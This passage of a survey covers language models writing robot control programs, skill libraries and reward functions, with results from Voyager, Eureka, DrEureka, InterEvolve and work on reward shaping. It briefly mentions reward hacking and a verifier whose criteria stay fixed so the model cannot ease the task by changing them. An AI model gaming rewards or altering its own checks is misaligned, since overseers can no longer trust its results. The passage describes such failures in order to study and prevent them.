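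Researchers used the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write programs for lifting and stacking cubes in simulation, and collected 252 that failed. A set of rules assigned each failure one of 14 labels, and a lookup table matched each label to short instructions. For example, if the gripper had grasped the cube but not raised it, the instruction was to call `lift` after the grasp. The model then had up to five retries. Each time, the simulator reset the scene and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

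| What the model received before each retry | Failures it recovered from within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 68.3% |
| Instructions for its own failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions for the task | 86.1% |

Instructions for the wrong failure helped about as much as instructions for the right one. The study is too small to establish that they are equally good, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points in favour of the wrong instructions to 4.8 points in favour of the right ones. But any benefit from matching the instructions to the failure must be much smaller than the 17 points gained from having instructions at all.

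A rough calculation suggests why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>5</sup>

On 700 other scenes, the model's first attempts succeeded 19.3% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 36.9% with the fixed instructions added. With these values the formula gives 66% and 90%, reasonably close to the measured 68.3% and 86.1%, although it treats all scenes as equally hard, which they aren't. On this account, the instructions improve the odds of each new draft without the model having to diagnose anything. They could therefore go into the prompt before the first attempt, which Aphale and Singh recommend testing.

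Showing the model its failed program and asking for an edit did much worse, with 21.4% recovered. That version also changed the wording of the request, so the cause is unclear. Good general advice can also be wrong for a particular task. The instructions for a failed grasp were to grip an object at its centre, but a nut has a hole there and the robot must grip the rim. On a nut-fitting task, the instructions lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

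These results come from a small model, easy tasks and very coarse feedback. A few sentences of general advice can cover most of the ways to fail at stacking two cubes. A trace like ASPIRE's contains facts about one run that no general advice could include, such as a navigation target too close to a table.

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that more specific feedback helped Claude Opus 5 revise programs for five difficult tasks, including plugging in a USB-C connector and hanging up a wrench. The initial programs succeeded 3% of the time. Average success reached 25% when the feedback gave only how each episode had ended, 36% when it gave the result of each motion, and 52% when it gave the result of each meaningful step of the program.

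In the wrench task, an agent given only the final outcome kept adjusting the last reaching movement and reached 7% success. The mistake came earlier, in the program's estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Reports on each step include the results of perception, which reports on each motion omit, and with step reports success rose to 90%. In the syringe-packing task, however, success was 90% with the outcome alone and 50% with step reports. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) also found that the benefit of richer feedback depended on the task. In one of its examples, a robot plays tic-tac-toe with rings. The program wrongly rejected a placement because its detector had merged two touching rings into one, so the agent had to repair the detector rather than the robot's movements.

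Chen and colleagues also found that writing a program and repairing one are different abilities. In another test, four models all started with success rates between 43% and 45%. After two rounds of feedback, Claude Opus 5 reached 74%, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, GPT-6 Astra reached 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 46%.

### Voyager's library of programs

A repair is worth more if the agent can use it again. A skill library is a store of programs or written procedures that have passed some acceptance test. The model for many later ones is Voyager, an agent that plays the building and survival game Minecraft, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built with GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. It works like this:

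1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt describes the agent's belongings, surroundings and health, lists the tasks it has completed or failed, and sets the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible.
2. GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do the task. The system converts the suggestion, together with feedback from the game, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then fetches the five stored programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.
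3. GPT-4 writes a program, which can call the programs it has just received.
4. The program runs. Messages from the game ("I need 2 more planks") and any error messages go back into the prompt.
5. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as the judge. It reads the agent's state and the task, decides whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests improvements if it hasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
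6. If the judge approves, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the library stores the program under the embedding of that description.

Since new programs can call old ones, a program for crafting an iron pickaxe doesn't have to explain again how to mine iron.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues also tested it with parts removed one at a time. When randomly ordered tasks replaced GPT-4's proposals, the agent found 93% fewer items, because it often attempted tasks far too early. Removing the judge reduced the number by 73%. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. The agent reached stone tools about as quickly as before, but took 29 rounds instead of 21 to reach iron tools. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one of three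 runs.

The library also helped in a new Minecraft world, where the agent started with no belongings and faced four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it completed all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds per task on average. Without it, the agent still completed 11 of the 12, but needed 26 to 36 rounds. Voyager's library increased completions more for AutoGPT, a weaker agent, which completed none of its 12 attempts alone and four with the library.

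The judge made mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. This kind of error discards a good program. Accepting a program that doesn't work is worse for a library, because the program is stored and later programs call it.

### Checking skills before and after storage

Later systems vary in what they require of a new skill. VLCP saves any helper function that Python can import without an error, and doesn't test whether the function does its job. In ASPIRE, the agent that made a repair proposes it as a skill, and a fresh agent then attempts the original task with it on some of the practice layouts. The skill enters the library only if this second agent also succeeds. Ge and colleagues validate each tool that their programming agent writes and freeze it before the evaluation, though a person may guide the revisions, as when they extended a pick-and-place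 tool to fold cloth.

An ASPIRE skill consists mainly of repair advice, whereas a Voyager skill is a program. It describes the signs of a failure, when the advice applies and what to do, with sample code where that helps. For the radio, the skill covers planning errors near an obstacle and advises trying other directions of approach, but ASPIRE does not store the rest of the radio program in the library.

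A skill that passes a test once may later stop working. For example, if the programs for a moka pot and a kettle share a function that grasps handles, and the agent changes this function to suit the kettle, the change may break the moka-pot program. Software engineers guard against this by rerunning old tests after every change. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, a 2024 system by Georgios Tziafas and Hamidreza Kasaei, similarly rechecks its earlier successes after it reorganizes the stored code. ASPIRE does not retest skills after adding them to its library. Lu and colleagues list this among its limitations because some skills may become outdated or misleading as the library grows.

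### Skill files for coding agents

Coding agents for ordinary software work now use skills in a common format. Each skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which starts with a short description of when to use the skill and then gives instructions in plain language. The folder can also hold scripts and reference material. The agent loads only the descriptions when it starts, and opens the instructions when a description fits the job. This lets it have many skills without filling its prompt.

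People write most of these files by hand, but in *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), agents write them. One agent attempts a set of questions, a second reads its failures alongside the correct answers and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one, and a third writes the skill folder. The system scores each new version on separate questions and keeps only the best few.

With Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5, the resulting skills raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.9% on questions about US Treasury documents, and from 26.6% to 38.7% on questions for which web searches return conflicting results. A skill from the second set, which has the agent keep searching before it settles on an answer, also raised accuracy on a different web-search test from 43.5% to 48.8%.

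This evidence is modest. Alzubi and colleagues ran each Treasury configuration once and chose between versions using just 17 questions, so a single answer could shift a version's score by almost six points. Their baseline was the same agent without skills, so the gains show that the agent's own skills are better than none, but not how they compare with skills written by an expert.

The study by Ge and colleagues includes a similar comparison for its robot tools. When four models controlled a simulated robot directly, by choosing positions for its fingertips, they succeeded in 18% of episodes across five tasks. With tools that a coding agent had written beforehand, they succeeded in 53%. Much of the gain came from the block-swapping task, where success rose from 0% to 95% because one of the tools already contained most of the procedure. Across the other four tasks, success rose from 22.5%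 to 42.5%.

### When a library helps

Lu and colleagues had ASPIRE build a skill library from up to 90 short tasks, then write programs for 20 longer ones without any practice. The table shows success rates in per cent for libraries built from different numbers of tasks. The columns on the right are for two of the longer tasks: turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket.

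| Tasks used to build the library | Average of all 20 | Moka pot, objects moved | Moka pot, instruction changed | Soup and sauce, instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| 25 | 13.7 | 30 | 2 | 68 |
| 50 | 21.5 | 84 | 68 | 2 |
| 90 | 30.5 | 100 | 26 | 70 |

The average rises steadily, which is good evidence that skills from short tasks carry over to longer ones. Results on individual tasks are much less predictable. Each single-task figure comes from one program run in 50 layouts, so the fall from 68% to 2% might mean that a newly added skill was misleading, or only that the model happened to write a bad program.

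An agent that can practise has less need of a skill library. On ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with the objects moved, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% when it started without stored skills and 97.0% when it carried skills over from one task to the next. Nearly all of the difference came from one task, pushing a plate to a stove. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% without stored skills and 97.0% with them. These were separate runs, so differences of two or three points mean little.

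A library can still make practice more efficient. Lu and colleagues gave an agent skills learned in simulation while it programmed a real two-armed robot, whose body and functions differed from those in the simulation. For lifting a soda can, the agent needed 6.6 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to reach its first success, compared with 61.9 million without the skill, and the final program succeeded 19 times out of 20 instead of 13. For placing a bowl on a plate, the final programs succeeded every time with or without the skill, but the skill cut the tokens from 8.7 million to 5.1 million. The researchers chose the skill for each task, so an agent that has to find the right one in a large library may save fewer tokens.

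The benefit of ready-made skills also depends on the strength of the model. In Embodied Skill Bench, they greatly helped a weaker model, but restricting the strongest model to them lowered its score. The study by Chen and colleagues suggests why. They gave every model the same expert skills and traced where each line of its first program came from. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24% of its lines itself, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 18% and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 12%, and these models were the most successful after two rounds of feedback. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra wrote only 4% to 7% new code and improved least. Kimi K3 used general skills that the human programmers had left out more than any other model did, but it gained only seven points.

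## Writing reward functions as code

Some skills are easier to score than to program. To spin a pen, a five-fingered robot hand has to coordinate about twenty joints many times a second, and nobody knows how to specify the right sequence of angles. But a few lines of code can measure how far the pen has turned and check whether the hand has dropped it. If a language model writes those lines, reinforcement learning can search for the movements. Pouring coffee, an example from Li and colleagues, would pose the same problem for the robot with the moka pot, because its library has no function for a steady pour.

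Instructions also tend to be closer to rewards than to motor commands. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* that people ask a robot to stand up, not to apply 15 newton-metres to its hip motor. Language models' training text contains plenty about standing up but very little about hip torques.

A reward function only scores behavior, so another process has to turn that score into motion. The speed of that process determines how long a person waits to see the result and how many drafts the model can try.

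### Filling in a reward formula

Language to Rewards keeps the wait short by leaving the model rather little to write. Engineers supply a set of simple reward terms in advance, and the model chooses the numbers in them:

1. GPT-4 receives the instruction and a template in English that describes common movements of the robot, with blanks for choices and quantities. It fills in the blanks.
2. GPT-4 then receives this description with a second prompt, which lists the functions that set the reward's parameters. It writes code that calls them.
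3. A motion optimizer called MuJoCo MPC searches in a physics simulator for the sequence of actions that would score best over the next short stretch of time. The robot carries out the action for the current moment, and the optimizer plans again from wherever the robot has ended up.

The reward always has the same form:

R(s, a) = −Σ w<sub>i</sub> · n<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>(s, a, ψ<sub>i</sub>))

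Here s is the current state and a is the action. Each r<sub>i</sub> measures how far a quantity is from its target ψ<sub>i</sub>, the function n<sub>i</sub> turns this error into a non-negative number, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of the term. The language model sets the targets and the weights. For example, it might set a target of 0.35 metres for the height of the robot's body, with a weight of 2. A robot at 0.25 metres then scores −0.2 on the term, and a robot at the right height scores 0, the maximum. If the user then asks for the body to be a little lower, the model only has to change the target.

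Because the optimizer needs no training, the user can watch the robot move and correct it straight away. In one session, four instructions took a simulated four-legged robot from standing up on its hind legs to moonwalking.

Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on nine tasks for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a many-jointed hand. Some instructions required knowledge of the world, such as one to head towards the sun in the early morning. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies. That gap depends on the functions the researchers gave the Code as Policies version. For the four-legged robot, it had functions to turn in a direction, walk at a given speed or set joint angles. It did well on tasks close to those functions or to the examples in its prompt.

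Without the English description in step 1, a model told to open a drawer often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for the hand approaching the handle. Such a reward gives the optimizer nothing to improve until the hand happens to touch the handle.

The fixed terms make the system stable but limit what it can express. For instance, it could not use a reward that changes during a task, and engineers had to write a new template for each type of robot body.

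### Writing the whole reward and asking a person

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the reward as free-form Python rather than use a fixed formula, then trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning. The prompt contains the instruction, a list of useful mathematical functions and a compact description of the environment, which an expert writes as a set of Python classes. A class for the robot might list its gripper's position and a function that checks whether the gripper holds a given object. The prompt can also include one example from a similar task.

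The model writes a dense reward, which gives partial credit along the way. A sparse reward for stacking cubes would give a point only once one cube rests on the other. A robot that moves at random will almost never achieve that, so it has little to learn from. A dense reward can give the robot points for approaching one cube, then for gripping it, and then for bringing it closer to the other.

The system runs the code to catch errors, which lowered the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person watches videos of the robot and comments in ordinary language. GPT-4 uses the comments to rewrite the reward, and training starts again. When Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to lie down, it ended up the wrong way round. They commented that its torso should face the other way, and after retraining, the robot lay down as they wanted.

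On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards performed about as well as expert-tuned rewards, or better, before any human feedback. The comparison is fairly strict because Xie and colleagues chose the training settings to suit the expert rewards. The evidence that feedback helps is weaker. On the stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt had included an example, but the improvement was smaller when the first reward was poor. Xie and colleagues also wrote the feedback themselves, although they relied only on the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would.

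### Eureka and the fitness function

A person can't review hundreds of rewards by watching videos after every training run. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead selected the best reward automatically, using a numerical score.

They adapted a formal definition of reward design from 2010. A reward design problem has four parts:

- M, the world: its possible states, the available actions and what each action leads to.
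- 𝓡, the set of all reward functions that one could write.
- A<sub>M</sub>, a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it.
- F, the fitness function, which gives any finished policy a single score.

The aim is to find the reward function R whose policy has the highest fitness:

R* = argmax<sub>R ∈ 𝓡</sub> F(A<sub>M</sub>(R))

The reward guides the policy at every step of training, while the fitness function grades the policy afterward. For pen spinning, the reward might give partial credit for turning the pen a few degrees, and the fitness might be the number of complete spins. Training directly on the number of spins would work badly, since an untrained hand never completes one.

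Eureka takes a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. It needs no template or worked example, because the source code already names the variables a reward can use. In outline, it works like this:

```
best = none
notes = none
repeat 5 times:
    ask GPT-4 for 16 reward functions,
        given the task, the environment code and the notes
    for each reward function that runs:
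        train a policy with it
        score the policy with the fitness function F
    winner = the reward function with the highest score this round
    notes  = the winner's code + a record of its training
    if winner scored higher than best:
        best = winner
return best
```

Sampling 16 functions at a time protects the search against broken code. If half of all drafts crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash would be (1/2)<sup>16</sup>, or about 1 in 65,000. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each environment, for a total of up to 400 reward functions.

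The following example, shortened from one in the paper, is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a given orientation. It keeps the original's terms and numbers but handles one robot at a time.

```python
def reward(object_rot, goal_rot, object_spin, fingertip_gap):
    off_target = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
    rotation   = exp(-30 * off_target)
    closeness  = exp(-10 * fingertip_gap)

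    speed = norm(object_spin)
    spin_penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0

    total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin_penalty
    return total, {"rotation": rotation,
                   "closeness": closeness,
                   "spin_penalty": spin_penalty}
```

The `rotation` term is 1 when the object has the right orientation, about 0.6 when it is 30 degrees off and about 0.01 when it is 90 degrees off. The `closeness` term is 1 when a fingertip is at the object's position and about 0.6 when the nearest fingertip is 5 centimetres away. GPT-4 replaced an earlier draft that used the distance itself as the reward, which would have rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object.

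As printed, the last term mostly penalizes fast spins less than slower ones, although it looks like a penalty for spinning the object too fast. It subtracts almost 0.2 just above the threshold speed of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A reader who relied on the variable names would miss this. Eureka's search doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because it keeps a reward only if the resulting policy scores well.

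The function returns each term separately so that Eureka can record how the terms change during training. Ma and colleagues call this record reward reflection. A fitness of zero alone doesn't show GPT-4 what to change. But if the report shows that `closeness` rose to 0.9 while `rotation` stayed at 0.01, the hand has learned to reach the object but gets almost no reward for beginning to turn it. Replacing 30 with a smaller number would give it some reward for a rough alignment. When GPT-4 received only fitness values instead of these reports, the average score on one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

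### What Eureka's results establish

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 29 simulated environments with 10 kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with the benchmarks' original rewards, which experienced researchers had written. According to the paper's summary, Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, they matched or did better than the human-written rewards on all 9 tasks of one benchmark and 15 of the 20 tasks of the other. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the summary's figure appears to include some ties.

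Eureka had a clear advantage in this comparison because it could choose among hundreds of candidate rewards using the same measure as the final evaluation. The human rewards also had an advantage because the training settings suited them. Both benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 had probably seen little of their rewards.

The search helped. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than 32 candidates written at once, so the gain didn't come only from having more drafts to choose from. On the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried it, starting Eureka from a human-written reward also gave better results than either the human reward or Eureka alone. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. That seems right to me, judging by the sample above, where the choice of variables is obvious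 and nearly all the difficulty is in the shapes and weights.

Eureka trained a simulated hand to spin a pen in two stages. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka generated, and then trained further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on the spin from scratch, did not complete a single turn, so success depended on the order of training as well as the reward.

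All of this depended on a fitness function that people wrote for each benchmark. For the two-handed tasks it measured whether the task had succeeded, and for the others it varied with the task. Eureka could query the function but did not help decide what it should measure. FOO left a similar decision to the person who wrote the LISP clause. If someone asks a robot to keep the glasses away from the edge of the table, then before Eureka can search for a reward, somebody has to decide whether to count broken glasses, minutes during which a glass stood too close, or something else.

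One of Ma and colleagues' own experiments shows that the choice matters. They taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the automatic reports. Twenty people then compared videos of this humanoid with videos of one trained on the best ordinary Eureka reward. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a little slower. (A policy can also score well by behaviour that nobody wanted, which is reward hacking.)

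Some newer versions of the loop also give this job to a model. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a Eureka-style method as a baseline. GPT-6 Astra builds the task environment and the evaluator before it writes any rewards, then compares the trained policies itself. This removes the need for a ready-made fitness function, but if the model misreads the task, the reward and the evaluator may contain the same mistake.

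### From the simulator to a real robot

*Eureka* tested its policies only in simulation. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) put a Eureka policy on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and it didn't walk at all. In simulation, a robot can often raise its score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for the highest score favours rewards that don't discourage this.

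DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt, asking GPT-4 to include reward terms for stability, smooth movement and other qualities that suit the task. Including these terms from the start lets GPT-4 balance them against the rest of the reward, and the search tests them all together. An engineer could instead add a penalty for high motor forces afterwards, but a penalty that is too large can teach a robot to barely move.

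The second addition deals with the simulator's physics, which never quite match the real world. Engineers commonly vary quantities such as friction during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. Choosing the range is difficult. If it is too narrow, the policy may fail on a real floor, and if it is too wide, the policy may learn little or use excessive force. DrEureka finds a range as follows:

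1. It takes the policy trained with the safety instruction and changes one physical quantity at a time, leaving the others at their normal values.
2. It runs the policy at each new value and notes whether the robot still succeeds. The lowest and highest values that work become the limits for that quantity.
3. GPT-4 receives the limits, decides which quantities to vary and picks a range within the limits for each. In one case it chose the lower half of the range for bounciness, on the grounds that the task did not involve bouncing.
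4. DrEureka trains a new policy for each of 16 such sets of ranges.

The researchers then tested the policies on a 5-metre indoor track with a target speed of 2 metres per second. Every row after the second uses the same DrEureka reward.

| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka reward, physics not varied | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka reward, physics not varied | 1.21 | 4.17 |
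| Full range between the tested limits | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's ranges, without the tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows differ in the safety instruction, and the robot stands still in the second but walks at 1.21 metres per second in the third. A different draft of the reward might have done better or worse, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large. GPT-4's knowledge of physics helped only when it was given measured limits. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies made the robot move jerkily and dangerously, and many tripped its power protection.

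The comparison with the human design is less decisive. The average of 1.66 is a fairer figure than the result of the best policy, because finding that policy meant running all 16 on the real robot. The human design also trained the robot to walk at many speeds, while DrEureka trained it only for the speed used in the test. Ma and colleagues treat the human design as a reference point and attach little importance to which performed better.

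They also used DrEureka to teach the robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no human design existed. The robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a tether to a person standing in the centre limited its movement. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes.

Later systems let agents write more of the training set-up. Li and colleagues describe HARBOR, a 2026 system in which agents write the reward, the environment and the training scripts for several simulators. On four tasks with a real robot, policies from three of the simulators succeeded in four to nine trials out of ten, while policies from the fourth succeeded in at most two. HARBOR's developers mainly attribute the fourth simulator's poor results to the difficulty of finding physical settings that gave stable control, so the problem that DrEureka addressed remains.

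### The cost of testing a reward

A language model can write a reward in one call, but testing it as Eureka does requires training a policy from scratch, which accounts for most of the expense. As a rough comparison, Eurekaverse, a 2024 system in which a language model writes practice terrain for a four-legged robot, reports that a full search costs about $15 in model fees and takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The search trains 40 policies, so each one uses less than 40 cents in model fees and nearly five hours on one graphics processor.

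Running without an error is weak evidence that the code works, although it is much easier to check. In a test of another system, ARPG, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 wrote complete training environments for several simulated tasks. On three of them, 9 out of 10 environments ran without an error, but none produced a successful policy.

Researchers have tried to save on training in several ways:

- CARD first checks whether a candidate reward ranks existing recordings of behaviour in the right order, and trains a policy only when it needs to.
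- URDP removes candidates that are redundant before running any simulation.
- ORSO tests candidates while training is under way and decides as it goes which ones deserve more. Its developers report up to eight times less computation.
- *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots that navigate, puts candidates through simple calculations and then short runs. Only those that pass get full training. Its search starts from a plain reward with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal.
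- *MLREF* (2026) keeps a pool of reward terms between rounds and builds each new reward as a weighted sum of them. It keeps the terms that helped and undoes changes that failed.
- *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) improves the reward and the policy together, where Eureka treats each candidate's training as a separate job.

Short tests of candidate rewards can mislead. RHyVE, which Li and colleagues also cover, briefly trained copies of the same half-trained policy on several rewards and compared the results. The comparison was unreliable while the policy was still incompetent. This makes sense, because a robot that can't yet pick up a cube can't show how well a reward teaches stacking. However, dropping a bad candidate would save the most training at this early stage.

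Other work tries to make each round of the search more productive. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes the candidates as a tree and gives the model the highest, lowest and average value of every reward term, along with success rates. *R^2E* (2026) assigns the model different roles during the search, arguing that Eureka and its successors sample from the model without giving it any role. BIRD, a comparison that gave six published methods the same budget, found that most of the differences between them were within the margin of error, so it is hard to say how much these refinements help.

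The Eureka-style baseline with GPT-6 Astra trains only four policies per task, in two rounds of two, compared with up to 400 in the original Eureka. Its developers chose four to match the training budget of the methods they were comparing, so although stronger models may need fewer drafts, this baseline is not evidence that four are enough.

### Testing rewards without training a policy

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) avoids a new training run for each reward. It trains one controller for a humanoid robot in advance, on recordings of people handling objects, and then leaves it unchanged. The controller takes a list of numbers, z, that selects a behaviour, so the system only has to work out the right z to try a new reward.

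It does this with a fixed collection of states saved from the controller's training, such as moments when the robot was touching or carrying a box. For each state s<sub>n</sub>, the controller has already learned a numerical description B(s<sub>n</sub>). The system calculates the reward r<sub>n</sub> for every saved state and takes a weighted average of the descriptions:

z ∝ Σ α<sub>n</sub> B(s<sub>n</sub>), where α<sub>n</sub> ∝ r<sub>n</sub> · exp(β r<sub>n</sub>)

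The constant β determines how strongly high-reward states dominate. If β were 2, a state with a reward of 1 would count more than five times as much as a state with a reward of 0.5. The resulting z steers the robot towards states similar to the high-reward ones. Calculating z takes only ordinary arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat at every step of the robot's movement.

The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a reward program made up of stages. If a robot has to kick a box to a mark, one stage might reward walking up to the box and the next might reward kicking it. Each stage has a condition for moving on to the next. The model chooses the stages and terms, while a numerical optimizer adjusts the weights and thresholds by running many variants in simulation. A separate verifier checks the results, such as whether the box reached the mark and whether the robot stayed upright and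 kept its hands off the box. A program written with a language model's help sets these criteria once from the instruction. They stay fixed after that, so the model can't make the task easier by changing them. A new reward program replaces the current best only if it does better by more than the normal variation between runs.

Xu and colleagues tested this on eight families of tasks, including carrying, tipping and kicking objects. A run counts as a success only if it meets every criterion.

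| Reward program | Success (%) | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0 | – |
| Written by a person, numbers optimized | 18.0 | 0.6 |
| Model's first draft | 32.2 | – |
| Model's first draft, numbers optimized | 34.6 | 0.6 |
| Revised by the model, numbers optimized | 86.5 | 2.1 |

The whole search for one family of tasks took 2.1 hours on one graphics processor, less than half the time Eurekaverse uses for a single policy, although the two systems do different jobs. The table is not a fair comparison of people and models, because only the numbers in the people's programs were changed, while the model could see how its programs failed and revise them. A fairer baseline is the model's own optimized first draft. The full search raised success from that draft's 34.6% to 86.5%, using three and a half times the computing time. Most of the gain came in the first round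 of revision, which brought success to 75.0%.

Dividing the reward into stages mattered most. When the model had to use a single stage, success fell to 44.7%. Dividing the task also helped in CurricuLLM, an earlier system that Li and colleagues describe, in which a model listed subtasks and wrote a reward for each. With these rewards, a simulated humanoid followed a target speed with an average error of 0.46 metres per second, compared with 1.13 for a single reward written in one go and 0.41 for a human design.

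InterEvolve also stores its finished reward programs in a skill library. On episodes that combined several earlier skills, such as carrying a box, putting it down and then kicking it, the model solved 17 of 30 with the full library and 1 of 30 without it. The stored programs almost never worked without revision, so the library helped by giving the model programs to adapt.

Reusing a trained controller saves training time, but a reward can only bring out movements that the controller already knows. Kicking remained the hardest family of tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of kicks in the training data. Rewards written for this controller can combine pushing, lifting and carrying in new ways, and the researchers ran two such programs on a real humanoid using its own camera. Teaching a hand to spin a pen would still require a new training run if none of its earlier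 training involved anything similar.

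## Reward code that trains the wrong behaviour

A single line of reward code can make the wrong behaviour the most rewarding one. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and then reach a goal within 200 steps, and reaching the goal earns 1 point. An untrained agent will rarely do both by chance, so the reward code also adds 0.1 points for every step the agent holds the key. An agent that picks up the key at step 10 and holds it until step 200 earns about 19 points from this bonus, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal.

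- If it reaches the goal at step 40, it has held the key for 30 steps and earns 30 × 0.1 + 1 = 4.
- If it holds the key until time runs out, it earns 190 × 0.1 = 19.

Training will therefore teach the agent to keep the key and stay away from the goal. (It could earn 20 by reaching the goal on the last step, but that is 160 steps later than necessary.) Reducing the bonus to 0.01 per step doesn't fix this, because finishing at step 40 earns 1.3 and holding the key without finishing earns 1.9. The bonus has to fall below 1/160, or about 0.006, before finishing at step 40 earns more than never finishing.

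If the code instead gives the 0.1 only once, when the agent picks up the key, an agent that reaches the goal earns more (1.1) than one that just keeps the key (0.1). The code must record that it has already given the bonus, since otherwise the agent could drop the key and pick it up again for more. Both versions are plausible translations of "reward the agent for getting the key", and they differ by only a line or two.

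### Shaping that keeps the best policy best

Reward shaping means giving extra reward for progress towards a goal. Even a one-time bonus can distort behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and a one-time bonus of 0.1 for picking up a key that opens the way. If the way is already open, the agent still earns more by fetching the key first (1.1) than by going straight to the goal (1), so it learns a pointless detour.

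In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, contrast it with the rewards that language models write. Potential-based shaping first gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s', the extra reward is

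F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number at or slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In effect, the agent receives the potential of the state it enters and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode of T steps, everything in between cancels:

Σ γ<sup>t</sup> F(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>) = γ<sup>T</sup> Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

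If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, shaping changes the total by −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent started. This change is the same for every policy, so the policy that was best without shaping is still best.

For the key, let Φ be 0.1 while the agent holds it and 0 otherwise, with γ equal to 1. Picking up the key adds 0.1, holding it adds nothing, and dropping it or ending the episode while holding it subtracts 0.1. Reaching the goal now earns 1 in total, keeping the key earns 0, and the detour gains nothing. The agent still gets 0.1 when it picks up the key, so the shaping can still guide training.

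Generated rewards usually lack this guarantee because nothing forces the model to write them in this form. Wang and colleagues note that their generated rewards omit the discount correction and may include other terms, such as a penalty for standing still. An engineer could restore the guarantee by having the model write only Φ and calculating F with fixed code.

Such shaping would help only where a correct reward already exists, because it is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy under the reward it adds to. In the key example, that reward is the 1 point for the goal. Eureka has GPT-4 write the entire reward, so there is no original reward for the shaping to add to.

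### Three ways a generated reward fails

Wang and colleagues tested generated rewards on 13 simulated tasks. Nine of them are in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and the other four involve simulated robots. In the one-shot version, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function from a description of the task, and a policy trained on it. In the refined version, the policy first trained on the draft for a trial period, which was 500 episodes in MiniGrid. Two simple rules then looked for problems:

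- An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task.
- An average reward and a success rate both below 0.1 suggest that the bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

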